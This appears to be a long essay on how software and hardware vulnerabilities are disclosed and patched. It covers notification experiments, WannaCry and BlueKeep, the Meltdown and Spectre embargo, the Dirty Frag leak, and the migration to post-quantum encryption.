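Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tried a similar experiment on 44,790 websites. Most ran old versions of WordPress, the publishing software, with flaws that a free update would remove. The other 925 were among the 10,000 most popular sites and had flaws that, as far as the researchers knew, their owners were unaware of. The researchers sent no notice to one fifth of the sites. For the others, they wrote to standard addresses such as "webmaster", the registered owner, the hosting company, or emergency response teams. They sent the first emails on 14 January 2016 and checked the results on 16 February.

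| Trial | Flaw | Fixed with a notice | Fixed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues, 8 days | Heartbleed | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 2 weeks | Controls and firewalls, best notices | up to 18% | about 11 points fewer |
| Stock and colleagues, 33 days | Old WordPress | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Stock and colleagues, 33 days | Flaws new to the owner | 12.6% | 2.2% |

Many WordPress sites would have updated anyway, so the notice made little difference to them. The owners of the other 925 sites had no update to install and no other way of learning about the flaw. That result slightly overstates the effect of the notices, because a February repair to one shared component fixed nine of the notified sites at once and, by chance, none in the group without notices. Without those nine, the share would still have been above 11%.

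Stock and colleagues could confirm the arrival of only 5.8% of their emailed reports. Half the WordPress emails sent to standard addresses bounced. When a site's owner read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. One hosting company threatened to sue the university, and others told customers to fix the flaw soon or their sites would go offline.

*Didn't You Hear Me?*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, later tested other channels, including telephone calls and social media, in a trial covering more than 24,000 web domains and found none clearly better than email. Çetin and colleagues' *Make notifications great again* (2017) found that writing to the operators of misconfigured name servers worked better than going through their customers.

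A notice that carried a consequence worked better than any of these. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied an Internet provider that moved customers with vulnerable equipment into a quarantine network, where they could see little except repair instructions. Although these customers could release themselves at any time, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who only got an email. Over half of those who heard nothing also fixed it, largely because many of the vulnerable devices were online only some of the time.

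### What private notices show about common knowledge

In the Heartbleed experiment, emailing operators raised patching by nearly 13 percentage points in eight days. If patching were mainly a coordination game, the emails should have achieved very little, because an email to one operator gives the reader no more confidence that others will act. The result supports the view that installing an update is mostly each operator's own decision, and that operators who don't install one usually lack the right information or the time.

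Judging by the table, publicity seems to have raised the share of owners who patched without any notice from a few per cent to more than a quarter, but to have had little effect on how much a notice added. Durumeric and colleagues wondered whether their emails had worked only because Heartbleed was famous. Li's team later found a gain of about 11 points for flaws that were not famous, and Stock's found about 10 points for flaws that the owners had never heard of. The trials measured different things over different periods, so the comparison is rough.

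None of these trials can show whether a public announcement works by creating common knowledge. Both groups in the Heartbleed experiment were exposed to the same news coverage, and researchers can't withhold that coverage from half the world's operators. They could come closer to testing this by sending every operator a list of its vulnerable machines and telling a random half how many firms in their industry had received such a list and how many had already acted. None of the three trials in the table included such a message. The extra information should make little difference for a flaw that each operator can fix alone, and more for preparations that depend on partners.

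### A stolen weapon and a quiet patch

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. In January 2017 the group advertised a set of tools for attacking Windows. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. Anyone who could send messages to that service could take over the machine without a password or a click by its user, so the attack could work as a worm.

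The theft made the shock predictable, at least to the NSA. The Washington Post later reported that the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft postponed all its February patches, citing an unspecified last-minute problem, and released the SMB patch on 14 March.

The bulletin rated the flaw critical, but Microsoft gave the same rating to flaws in several other bulletins it published that day. Microsoft did not mention the theft, name whoever had reported the flaw, or suggest that this patch was more urgent than the rest, so an operator who installed updates every quarter had no particular reason to hurry.

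Microsoft may have had good reasons for this. The thieves already had a working exploit, but other attackers did not, and a louder announcement would have pointed them to the right patch to study. That reasoning no longer applied after 14 April, when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Microsoft announced within a day that it had already patched the flaws behind most of the leaked tools. Within two weeks, researchers scanning the Internet had found DoublePulsar, the NSA's companion back door, on tens of thousands of machines.

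### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak, someone released WannaCry, a worm built around EternalBlue. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore them, and scanned the local network and the Internet for more machines to infect. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. Renault stopped work at several factories, and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica told staff to switch off their computers. Estimates of total damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The British and American governments later blamed North Korea.

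WannaCry slowed on its first day because of a mistake or precaution by its developers. Before encrypting anything, the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed the address and registered it, without knowing at first what effect that would have.

The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the WannaCry-infected machines it observed ran Windows 7, and their owners could have installed the free March patch at any time. Much of the early reporting blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. XP machines were a small part of the problem, partly because the exploit tended to crash them before the worm could spread. Microsoft released a free patch for XP only after the attack had begun.

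England's National Health Service (NHS) is WannaCry's best-documented victim, because the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, investigated the attack's effect on it. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The government later put the cost at £92 million.

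NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, had sent trusts critical alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, the second of them two weeks after EternalBlue became public. It told the auditors that every infected organisation had machines that were unpatched or too old to have a patch. The health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed its advice. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the cyber security of 88 trusts, and none had passed.

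These alerts resembled the emails in the notification trials. They went to the right organisations and described the repair, but they did not list each trust's unpatched machines, and trusts faced no consequences for ignoring them. A more urgent bulletin from Microsoft in March might have prompted some trusts to act, but it seems unlikely to have persuaded all those that took no action after 28 April, when the exploit was already public.

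Of the 80 trusts, 46 were not infected but had trouble because they shut down email and other systems as a precaution or relied on organisations that had gone offline. A hospital could therefore patch everything and still lose a day's work, as in the example of the hospital and the laboratory on a shared network. For these trusts, the benefit of patching did depend on what others had done.

WannaCry gave operators a strong warning to install the March patch. Yet on 27 June, 46 days later, another worm called NotPetya used EternalBlue to spread through companies including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to enter patched ones, so one unpatched machine could endanger the rest of a network. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese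 chip maker TSMC.

### BlueKeep

Microsoft handled BlueKeep, the next such flaw, very differently. It was in Remote Desktop, the Windows service that lets people use a computer from somewhere else, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported it. As with the SMB flaw, attackers could exploit it without a password and use it to spread a worm. Microsoft released the patch on 14 May 2019, almost exactly two years after WannaCry, and explained the same day that malware using the flaw could spread from computer to computer as WannaCry had. It also released free patches for Windows XP and Server 2003.

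The warnings about BlueKeep continued for weeks. On 30 May Microsoft reminded users to patch and noted that WannaCry had struck nearly two months after the release of a patch for the flaw it exploited. On 4 June the NSA, which seldom gave the public advice about particular patches, urged administrators to act. On 17 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that it had used the flaw to take control of a test machine. An administrator who had to persuade a reluctant manager to allow downtime could cite the NSA, whereas in 2008 operators had only the word of Kaminsky and a few DNS experts.

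Remote Desktop machines that face the Internet are easy to find, so outsiders could count how many were still vulnerable. Robert Graham, who runs Errata Security, scanned the Internet two weeks after the patch. BitSight, a company that rates other companies' security, scanned repeatedly through the summer. Jan Kopriva of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer monitoring service, estimated the number much later from public scanning data.

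| Date | Days since the patch | Vulnerable machines facing the Internet | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2019 | 14 | 923,671 | Graham |
| 31 May 2019 | 17 | 972,829 | BitSight |
| 2 July 2019 | 49 | 805,665 | BitSight |
| 23 July 2019 | 70 | 788,214 | BitSight |
| November 2020 | about 550 | about 245,000 | Kopriva |

No BlueKeep worm appeared. In September 2019 the makers of Metasploit, the toolkit that had included an exploit for the DNS flaw, released one for BlueKeep. In early November Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, found that someone was using it against decoy machines he had set up. Hutchins examined the decoys' crashes and found that the attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software. They were attacking a list of addresses, and the program did not spread by itself.

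### Did the loud warnings work?

The counts of vulnerable machines don't support the conclusion that Microsoft's louder warning in 2019 prevented a disaster like the one that followed its quieter warning in 2017. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it exploited. On 12 July 2019, 59 days after the BlueKeep patch, roughly 800,000 vulnerable machines still faced the Internet, several times as many as WannaCry had infected. A reliable worm released that day would have had plenty of machines to infect.

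The warnings did not produce fast patching among these machines either. BitSight's count fell by 17% in June, or about 5,200 machines a day, and then by only about 830 a day for the first three weeks of July. By comparison, the share of popular sites vulnerable to Heartbleed had fallen by nearly three quarters over eight weeks. Nobody can say how much of the 17% drop was due to the warnings from the NSA and Microsoft, because there is no group of unwarned operators to compare against. Some of the drop probably came from owners closing the service to the Internet or retiring old computers.

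The difficulty of the exploit explains more of the difference between WannaCry and BlueKeep. The NSA's engineers had spent several years making EternalBlue reliable, after early versions often crashed their targets, and the Shadow Brokers published it a month after the patch. Attackers who wanted to use BlueKeep had to build their own exploit. Several security companies built one within weeks but kept the details private. The public Metasploit version appeared 115 days after the patch, needed a person to choose settings for each kind of target, and often crashed the machine, which would keep a worm from spreading far.

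A worm using BlueKeep would also have reached fewer machines inside an organisation. Windows computers ran the SMB service by default, so WannaCry could spread from one infected laptop to almost every unpatched machine in an office. BlueKeep was a flaw in Remote Desktop, which was off by default, and it did not affect Windows 8 or 10.

In 2019 administrators still remembered WannaCry, and many organisations had changed their patching routines since the attack. Microsoft could compare BlueKeep to WannaCry without further explanation, which it could not have done with a similar warning in March 2017, before the attack. The effect of Microsoft's warning therefore can't be separated from the effect of people's memory of WannaCry.

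The best argument for the loud warnings is that they seem likely to have persuaded large companies to patch computers behind their firewalls, where outside scans can't reach. Those patches would have reduced the harm if a worm had come. The warnings also had little downside in this case. They showed attackers that BlueKeep was worth the effort, but anyone able to build the exploit could have learned that from the patch. Microsoft was probably right to warn so loudly in 2019, but the fact that no worm appeared is weak evidence of that.

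### Notices in 2025 and 2026

AI has made slow patching more dangerous, but operators have not sped up. The median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to be using is 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

Many operators who read a notice still do not regard the repair as their job. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 24 people at hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries for *Behind the Curtain* (2025), to learn why campaigns to fix websites typically get a response or a repair from only 20% to 30% of recipients. Most of the companies received such notices routinely and could deal with them. They removed malware and fraudulent pages, but they considered flaws in a customer's website to be the customer's responsibility. Hosting fees are low and break-ins happen every day, so the companies had little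 reason to do more, and better-worded emails will not change that.

The British government has tried tracking each flaw until somebody fixes it. Its vulnerability monitoring service scans more than 6,000 public bodies, including hospitals and doctors' surgeries. CSO Online's *Vulnerability monitoring service secures public-sector websites faster* (2026) reported that the median time to fix general flaws had fallen from 53 days to 32, and the average for DNS flaws from 50 days to eight. These figures have no comparison group, so other changes may account for part of the improvement. But the large fall for DNS flaws suggests that persistent tracking helps, and the infected NHS trusts had nothing like it in 2017. In 2026 the NCSC also began writing to operators who have never signed up for its alerts. Netcraft, the contractor, mentioned an experimental design in *A Decade of Proactive Protection*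 (2026) but did not report results.

The latest comparison of operators who did and did not receive a private notice covers the French shipping industry. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, Vallet and Monnier (2026) examined 129 shipowners, ports and related organisations in March 2026, when attacks on Western interests in the Middle East had raised fears of online retaliation. They found databases open to the Internet, servers with known flaws and a file of access keys that anyone could read. That month, individual reports with advice on repairs went out for 43 of the organisations' web domains.

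When Vallet and Monnier scanned again in November, 23 of 44 serious problems (52%) had disappeared where they had sent a report, compared with 19 of 35 (54%) where they had not. They concluded that a single private email had no measurable effect.

The comparison is too small to contradict the earlier trials. With so few problems in each group, chance could move the difference by about 20 points either way, so the comparison could easily miss a gain as large as the one for Heartbleed. Vallet and Monnier don't say they assigned the reports at random, and some organisations in the group without a report may have received one. They also checked only once, eight months later, so they would have missed an effect like that of the Heartbleed emails, which made operators act weeks sooner.

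The newspaper *Le marin* also published a summary of the findings on 4 April, without naming the organisations. Organisations that had received no report could learn from it that about a hundred French maritime companies were vulnerable, but not whether they were among them. The study therefore compared a private report plus a public warning with a public warning alone, and had no unwarned control group.

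## Meltdown and Spectre: a seven-month embargo and whom it left out

On 1 June 2017, researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about a flaw in nearly every modern computer. The three chip makers planned to publish it on 9 January 2018, and they decided which vendors would learn of it early enough to write patches for operators to install. The flaw became public six days ahead of schedule. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could soon announce that their cloud customers were largely protected, while many smaller firms were hearing of the flaw for the first time.

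### A flaw in how processors guess

A processor works much faster than the memory it reads from. While data arrives, it predicts what a program will do next and starts on that work, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but, as Communications of the ACM explained, the discarded work leaves traces in the chip that a malicious program can detect.

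Suppose such a program tries to read the first letter of a password without permission. The processor may start on the request before it finishes checking permission. The program's next instruction uses the letter to fetch one of 26 pieces of harmless data, one for each letter of the alphabet. If the letter is S, the processor fetches the nineteenth piece. When the check fails, the processor discards the letter, but the nineteenth piece stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The program then times how long each of the 26 pieces takes to arrive. The nineteenth arrives fastest, which shows that the letter was S.

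Meltdown lets an ordinary program read memory that belongs to the operating system. With Spectre, the attacker steers the processor's guesses about which instructions come next in another program, so that the program's data leaks. Both attacks require the attacker to first run code on the machine. That is easy on a cloud server that many customers share, and any website can run code in a visitor's browser.

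The fault lay in the chips, and Manion (2018), in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, his testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of CERT/CC, said that only redesigned chips would fully cure most of the flaws. Until then, several industries had to work around them:

- Chip makers had to change their microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that they can update.
- Operating system makers had to hide the system's memory from ordinary programs. Moving between the two then takes longer, and Schneier (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, put the worst slowdown at almost a third.
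- Makers of compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs, had to produce code that avoids the dangerous guesses.
- Browser makers had to stop websites from using the attack.
- Cloud providers had to install the other changes and restart their machines.

A delay in one industry held up others. FreeBSD, a free operating system, wanted to use a new compiler feature to defend against Spectre. Tetlow (2018), the project's security officer, wrote in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* that its existing releases relied on older compilers that might never get the feature.

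### Who learned, and when

Jann Horn of Project Zero was one of the researchers who found the flaws. Under its usual 90-day limit, Project Zero would have published on 30 August. Intel (2018) told a House committee in a letter of 31 January that Project Zero had extended the deadline to January after consulting the companies. Members of the response effort later described those months, some of them on a conference panel reported in TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). Greg Kroah-Hartman gave the Linux kernel developers' side in a talk covered by eWeek (2018).

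| Date | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team |
| 25 October | Some Linux kernel developers, through rumours |
| End of November | Red Hat, officially |
| Late December | FreeBSD |
| 3 January 2018 | US-CERT, CERT/CC and the public |

Google joined the embargo late by accident. The finders had noted in their report that Google itself did not know about the flaws, but the chip makers assumed Horn had told his colleagues. Google, which makes a browser, a phone operating system and a cloud service, therefore lost 45 days. As a simple remedy, Matt Linton of Google's response team recommended telling everyone under an embargo who else is under it.

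According to Kroah-Hartman, Intel told the Linux vendors SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, about the flaws separately and forbade them to talk to one another, so each devised a different solution. Intel never told Oracle, and it left out Debian, whose system he thought far more people ran. The kernel developers pleaded with Intel until it let them talk to each other in the last week of December.

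Collaboration in the larger group improved sooner, after chip makers, researchers and a few vendors met in person in early November. Eric Doerr of Microsoft said it increased by an order of magnitude. At the meeting, Google engineer Paul Turner explained his compiler-based defence against Spectre to Microsoft and other vendors, which Doerr found remarkable because the companies were rivals. Linton recalled that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another." These are the participants' impressions, and nobody measured the change. The meeting came five months after the report, whereas in 2008 the DNS vendors met before anyone wrote a patch.

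Other people were also finding the flaw. Michael Schwarz and his colleagues at Graz University of Technology in Austria finished an exploit on 3 December and immediately emailed Intel. Nine days later, Intel told them that it already knew about the flaw, that their discovery was top secret, and when they could reveal it, according to a Verge article reposted in Nexus Decode's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018).

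### How the secret came out

Linux developers work in public, so their defence against Meltdown went through open review in November 2017. They had a cover story, because the change also strengthened an older protection that hides where the kernel sits in memory. But it slowed computers down, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project and usually resists such changes, accepted it anyway. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) quotes Kees Cook, a Google engineer who knew the secret, on how outsiders reacted: "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong."

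Rumours of a processor flaw had begun before the review, according to *Notes from the Intelpocalypse* (Corbet, 2018). The British website The Register wrote about the flaw on 2 January, and Intel and Google went public the next day.

Developers had no cover story for the Spectre fixes. Cook said that mentioning speculative execution in public would have given the flaw away, so developers wrote the fixes in private. Corbet found that the fixes were in poor shape when the embargo ended and that some did not fix what they were supposed to. The developers could not have brought in outside reviewers without giving up secrecy. The DNS vendors had avoided this problem because their patch did not point to Kaminsky's method.

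### Whom the chip makers told

Intel wrote to Congress that before the leak it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users. These included Microsoft, Amazon and two Chinese companies, the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud provider Alibaba, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said the National Security Agency "did not know about these flaws" either.

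Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought the Chinese government had almost certainly found out about the flaws, because it routinely monitors such companies' communications. Researchers had no evidence that anyone misused the information, and Alibaba called the suggestion baseless. Intel replied that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January but that the news leaked first.

SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) reported that none of the seven companies that answered the House committee had told US-CERT or CERT/CC about the flaws before they became public. Senators put similar questions to twelve companies. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018), Senate committee chairman John Thune said at a July 2018 hearing that only IBM had contacted the US government before the flaws were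 disclosed.

The vendors had a serious reason for leaving governments out. A government can be both a customer and a regulator, and a company that tells one government will have to explain to the others why it did not tell them. Microsoft already had a programme that gave approved governments five days' notice of flaws. Manion pointed out that Meltdown and Spectre became public six days early, so the programme would have given those governments no advance warning.

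Projects without a company behind them got little or no warning. FreeBSD learned of the flaws around Christmas, about eleven days before the news broke, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. DragonFly BSD, a relative of FreeBSD, got no warning and had fixes within about 48 hours of publication. Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, inferred from this that users could have had the fixes almost six months earlier. That may be right, although by January the DragonFly developers could also read what Linux had done.

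Theo de Raadt, who leads a third such project, OpenBSD, called the process "selective disclosure", according to Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*. His critics think it is unwise to trust him with a secret. One complained that when someone told de Raadt about another processor flaw, he wanted to publish as soon as possible instead of working with other vendors. That critic, quoted in isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*, conceded that de Raadt was not accused of agreeing to an embargo and then breaking it. Manion would wait until shortly before publication to tell vendors who refuse long embargoes, which gives them some time but little opportunity to spoil the plan.

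### What uneven preparation did

Smaller cloud companies had to start responding on the day the news broke, while the largest, according to Digital Journal, had been given at least 60 days' notice. That day, DigitalOcean, which serves small businesses, wrote in *A Message About Intel Security Findings* that Intel's strict embargo had limited DigitalOcean's understanding of the danger.

Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reported that DigitalOcean joined Linode, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Vultr to pool information. More than 25 smaller providers soon shared a chat channel, and Amazon's cloud division joined them. Linode's director of operations called the links they exchanged "absolutely critical". Within days, these competitors had set up the kind of exchange that the chip makers' group had lacked for five months. Even so, DigitalOcean did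 not restart the last machines in its twelve data centres until 17 April, 104 days after the news.

More time did not guarantee better patches. Intel had known about the flaws for seven months, yet on 22 January it told customers to stop installing its Spectre microcode update because computers were restarting unexpectedly, according to a report from The Verge quoted in ePanorama's *‘Kernel memory leaking’ Intel processor design flaw* (2018). DigitalOcean had not installed that update, so its late start did no harm in this case. Microsoft's first Meltdown updates for Windows 7 and Server 2008 let any user take complete control of the computer, a worse flaw than the one they fixed. Another Windows update left some computers with AMD processors unable to start.

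Manion blamed the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, the short notice. The secrecy may also have reduced testing, as it did for the DNS supplier Nominum in 2008.

Operators also received contradictory advice. US-CERT, which had no time to prepare, at first pointed them to an advisory that said only a new processor would fully remove the flaws. Schneier called this ridiculous, because every processor on sale was also vulnerable. US-CERT then told people to patch. On 31 January, nine days after withdrawing its own update, Intel told Congress that every user should install updates as soon as they appeared. By July, Manion was advising people to consider whether they needed these updates. He thought individuals might gain little, and warned operators of industrial control systems not to install them without significant testing.

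### How many organisations can keep a secret

Telling more organisations raises the risk of a leak. If each organisation under an embargo has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that none of n organisations leaks is 0.99ⁿ.

| Organisations told | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |

In this example, admitting a fifty-first organisation raises the chance of a leak by about 0.6 percentage points. If an early leak would do 1,000 units of harm, the extra risk adds about 6 units of expected harm. Telling an organisation is worthwhile if its preparation would prevent more harm than that. A cloud provider with many customers would probably meet this test, but a company that could do nothing with the information until the patches were ready would not.

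Telling some organisations later greatly reduces the estimated chance of a leak. Suppose each organisation's 1% risk of leaking builds up evenly over a 26-week embargo. If 50 organisations know from the start and another 150 learn two weeks before publication, the chance of a leak is about 46%, compared with 87% if all 200 know throughout. A leak in the last two weeks also does less harm, because most fixes exist by then. Manion likewise told the Senate that broader disclosures need shorter embargoes.

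The table depends on the assumption that each organisation's risk is independent of the others'. This hides several things:

- Members can share a weakness. If all 200 rely on one insecure mailing list, a single break-in exposes the secret, and a leak may be more or less likely than the table suggests, depending on the list.
- The risk per member can rise as the group grows. A vendor that expects someone else to talk has a reason to publish first. If the risk rises to 2% each in a group of 200, a leak becomes 98% likely.
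- Members differ. Manion knew of no leaks by US-CERT or its sister teams in government, and of only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases.
- People outside the group can find the flaw themselves, as the team in Graz did, or recognise the repair.

The last of these ended the Meltdown embargo, so including fewer people would not have saved it. Doerr estimated that thousands of people were working on the flaws, and no insider is known to have leaked them. If each person had carried a 1% risk of leaking, the secret would almost certainly have come out within seven months, so the real risk per person must have been far lower.

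Cook defends the narrow embargo by arguing that a leak in July 2017 would have left everyone without fixes for months. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer on the same panel, answered that spies had probably been reading the vendors' messages all along, so openness would have helped defenders more than attackers. Nobody has evidence that spies knew about the flaws. If Huang was right, the secrecy mainly held back ordinary criminals and the defenders who were left out.

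Manion considered the process reasonably successful but thought the vendors had worried too much about leaks. That seems fair, particularly for the last two months. By November the suspicious Linux change was public and many fixes were under way, so telling Debian, the smaller cloud firms and CERT/CC would have added little risk and given them time they needed. It is harder to fault the vendors for keeping the group small in the summer, when nobody had a fix to share.

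### Rules written since

Intel quickly changed its practice and told the Linux developers in advance about Foreshadow, a related flaw that became public on 14 August 2018. Thomas Gleixner, a senior kernel developer, wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* (2018) that this time Intel had let everyone involved talk to each other. Kroah-Hartman said that Windows and Linux developers now had a "wonderful back channel" and were fixing bugs for each other.

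The kernel developers also wrote down how they would handle secret hardware flaws. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*, a chip maker sends the details through an encrypted mailing list to a small response team, which is separate from the team for software flaws. The hardware team sends reports of ordinary software bugs to the software team. The developers agree to a shared memorandum of understanding, but they refuse to sign individual non-disclosure agreements in their role as kernel developers. In 2017, agreements with separate companies had made it risky for them to speak to each other.

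In June 2017, the month Intel received its report, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published guidelines for disclosures that involve many vendors. It issued a new version, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, in 2020. HackerOne lists clear communication, a quick response to early disclosure, and the use of coordinators when appropriate among the new version's guiding concepts. The guidelines are only recommendations. In 2018 Intel said it had followed the CERT guide and an international standard, so better rules alone would probably not have changed whom it told.

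CERT/CC has tried to make the process more exact with Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder published in 2022. It defines the messages that finders, vendors and coordinators send each other and the stages a case passes through. It tracks what each participant has done with the report, whether an embargo is proposed, active or over, and whether a fix, a public exploit or attacks exist. Under the protocol, participants who propose different embargo lengths should accept the shortest and then negotiate an extension, so that disagreement does not leave them without an embargo. Each participant reports its progress, so the others do not have to guess the way the chip makers guessed about Google. People still choose whom to invite, even if software carries the messages.

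Manion doubted that one global coordinator could handle every large case, and preferred a more formal network. CERT/CC already worked with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. AI developers face a similar problem when one flaw affects many companies' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that recipients of reports about such flaws do not pass them on by default. They built a form that sends one report to several developers and coordinators.

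### Dirty Frag and the public fix

Dirty Frag, the Linux kernel flaw whose embargo failed in May 2026, was in software, so the hardware process did not apply. Hyunwoo Kim reported it to the kernel team on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the kernel's networking mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

On 1 May, Kroah-Hartman publicly explained why his team would not warn distributions about flaws in advance. In a message quoted in Hacker News' *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions* (2026), he wrote that if the team told anyone early, it would have to "tell everyone about everything". He said legal and government agencies would not let it operate any other way. In 2017 Intel chose to warn some parties and not others, which the kernel team's rule does not allow. The rule also means the finder has to warn the distributions.

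Kim did so on 7 May, a week after his report. His timeline, quoted on the forum Lemmy (2026), shows that he sent the details and a working exploit to the distributions' private list under a five-day embargo. They had agreed in advance that he would publish if anyone else did, and someone else published that same day. "No patch or CVE exists," Kim wrote, according to The Record (a CVE is a flaw's catalogue number). Because of this agreement, Kim could publish at once after checking with the maintainers, but the distributions had had less than a day to prepare.

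The outsider, a developer named Trevor, had worked from the public fix and told iTnews that "there was no magic involved" (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). A researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *DirtyDecrypt PoC Released for Linux* (2026) called building an exploit this way "standard practice once a security-relevant fix lands in a public tree." About a week later, someone worked out another kernel flaw from a quiet public fix, according to users in the OpenWrt Forum thread *Yet another critical kernel vulnerability in Linux kernel* (2026).

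AI models can do such reading with little effort, as Lee's test on Firefox showed, and an attacker could soon check every change to a major project. Suppose outsiders have a 2% chance each day of recognising that a public change fixes a security flaw. Over the 12 days between Kim's report and his planned publication, they would have a 22% chance of doing so. If AI raises the daily chance to 20%, the 12-day chance rises to 93%, even if every member of the embargo keeps quiet. The cover story for the Meltdown change held for weeks, but it would probably fail much sooner if an AI model were comparing each change with known kinds of flaw.

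Linux could prepare fixes in private, tell the distributions first, and publish each fix only on the day the distributions release it, so that outsiders would have nothing to read beforehand. This would require the kernel team to give some people early notice, which Kroah-Hartman says it may not do, and it would remove public review, whose absence hurt the Spectre fixes. Alternatively, Linux could end the embargo once a fix is public and immediately tell every distribution that the fix matters.

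Distributions can also use AI models to read the public code. If a model can help an attacker spot a fix like the one for Copy Fail, it should be able to help Debian spot it the same day, without anyone having to point it out. Debian would still have to build and test a new kernel before the attacker finished an exploit.

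## Quantum computers and today's encryption: proving a threat without publishing it

In 2017 the chip makers hid a flaw because anyone who learned of it could have used it. The flaw that a quantum computer would exploit has been public since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed how such a machine could break the encryption behind most Internet connections, but nobody has yet built one large enough. The open questions are how large the machine has to be and who will have one first. On 31 March 2026 researchers at Google announced that it could be about twenty times smaller than earlier estimates. They kept the method secret and published a mathematical proof that they had it.

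### How a quantum computer would find a private key

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret while others listen. Each has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used kind, everyone uses the same point P on a curve and the same rule for adding points. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point Q = kP, the sum of k copies of P. Computing Q from k is quick, but ordinary computers have no practical way to compute k from Q when k has 256 binary digits.

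Shor's method finds k from a repeating pattern. Because Q = kP, the point uP + vQ equals (u + kv)P for any two numbers u and v. If k is 7, then u = 10 and v = 3 give 31P, and so do u = 17 and v = 2. The answer repeats whenever u rises by k and v falls by one, so the spacing of the repeats reveals k. An ordinary computer would have to try far too many pairs to find a repeat. A quantum computer can hold all the pairs at once in a superposition, a state that combines many possible values. Reading that state would produce one random pair, so the machine first applies a Fourier transform, which makes values that don't fit the pattern cancel out. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that one run then yields k more than half the time. A related calculation breaks RSA, the other common public-key method.

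An attacker with someone's private key could read that person's traffic or forge their digital signature, which proves who sent a message or made a program. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries traffic for many websites, warned that an attacker could then use any automatic software update to break in.

Encrypted data is at risk even before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break today's encryption, because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Suppose a laboratory sends a genetic test result in 2026 that the patient wants to keep private for 30 years. If someone builds the computer in 2035, an eavesdropper who saved the message can read it 21 years too early. If the laboratory upgrades its encryption in 2030, the upgrade protects only what it sends from then on.

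Attackers can't forge signatures until a sufficiently powerful quantum computer exists, so most organisations upgraded encryption first. Cloudflare argued that the priorities would reverse if such a machine were only a few years away: "data leaks are severe, but broken authentication is catastrophic."

### Both ends of a connection

Post-quantum cryptography is a set of methods that run on ordinary computers and that experts believe quantum computers can't break. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US technical standards, published the first of them in 2024. The patch therefore exists, but it works only if both ends of a connection install it. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memo from the White House budget director to federal agencies, set out how a browser and a website combine the old method with the new:

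1. The browser sends two public keys, one of the old kind and one post-quantum.
2. If the website's server supports both, it replies with its own half of each exchange.
3. Each side works out two shared secrets and mixes them into the key for that session, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods.
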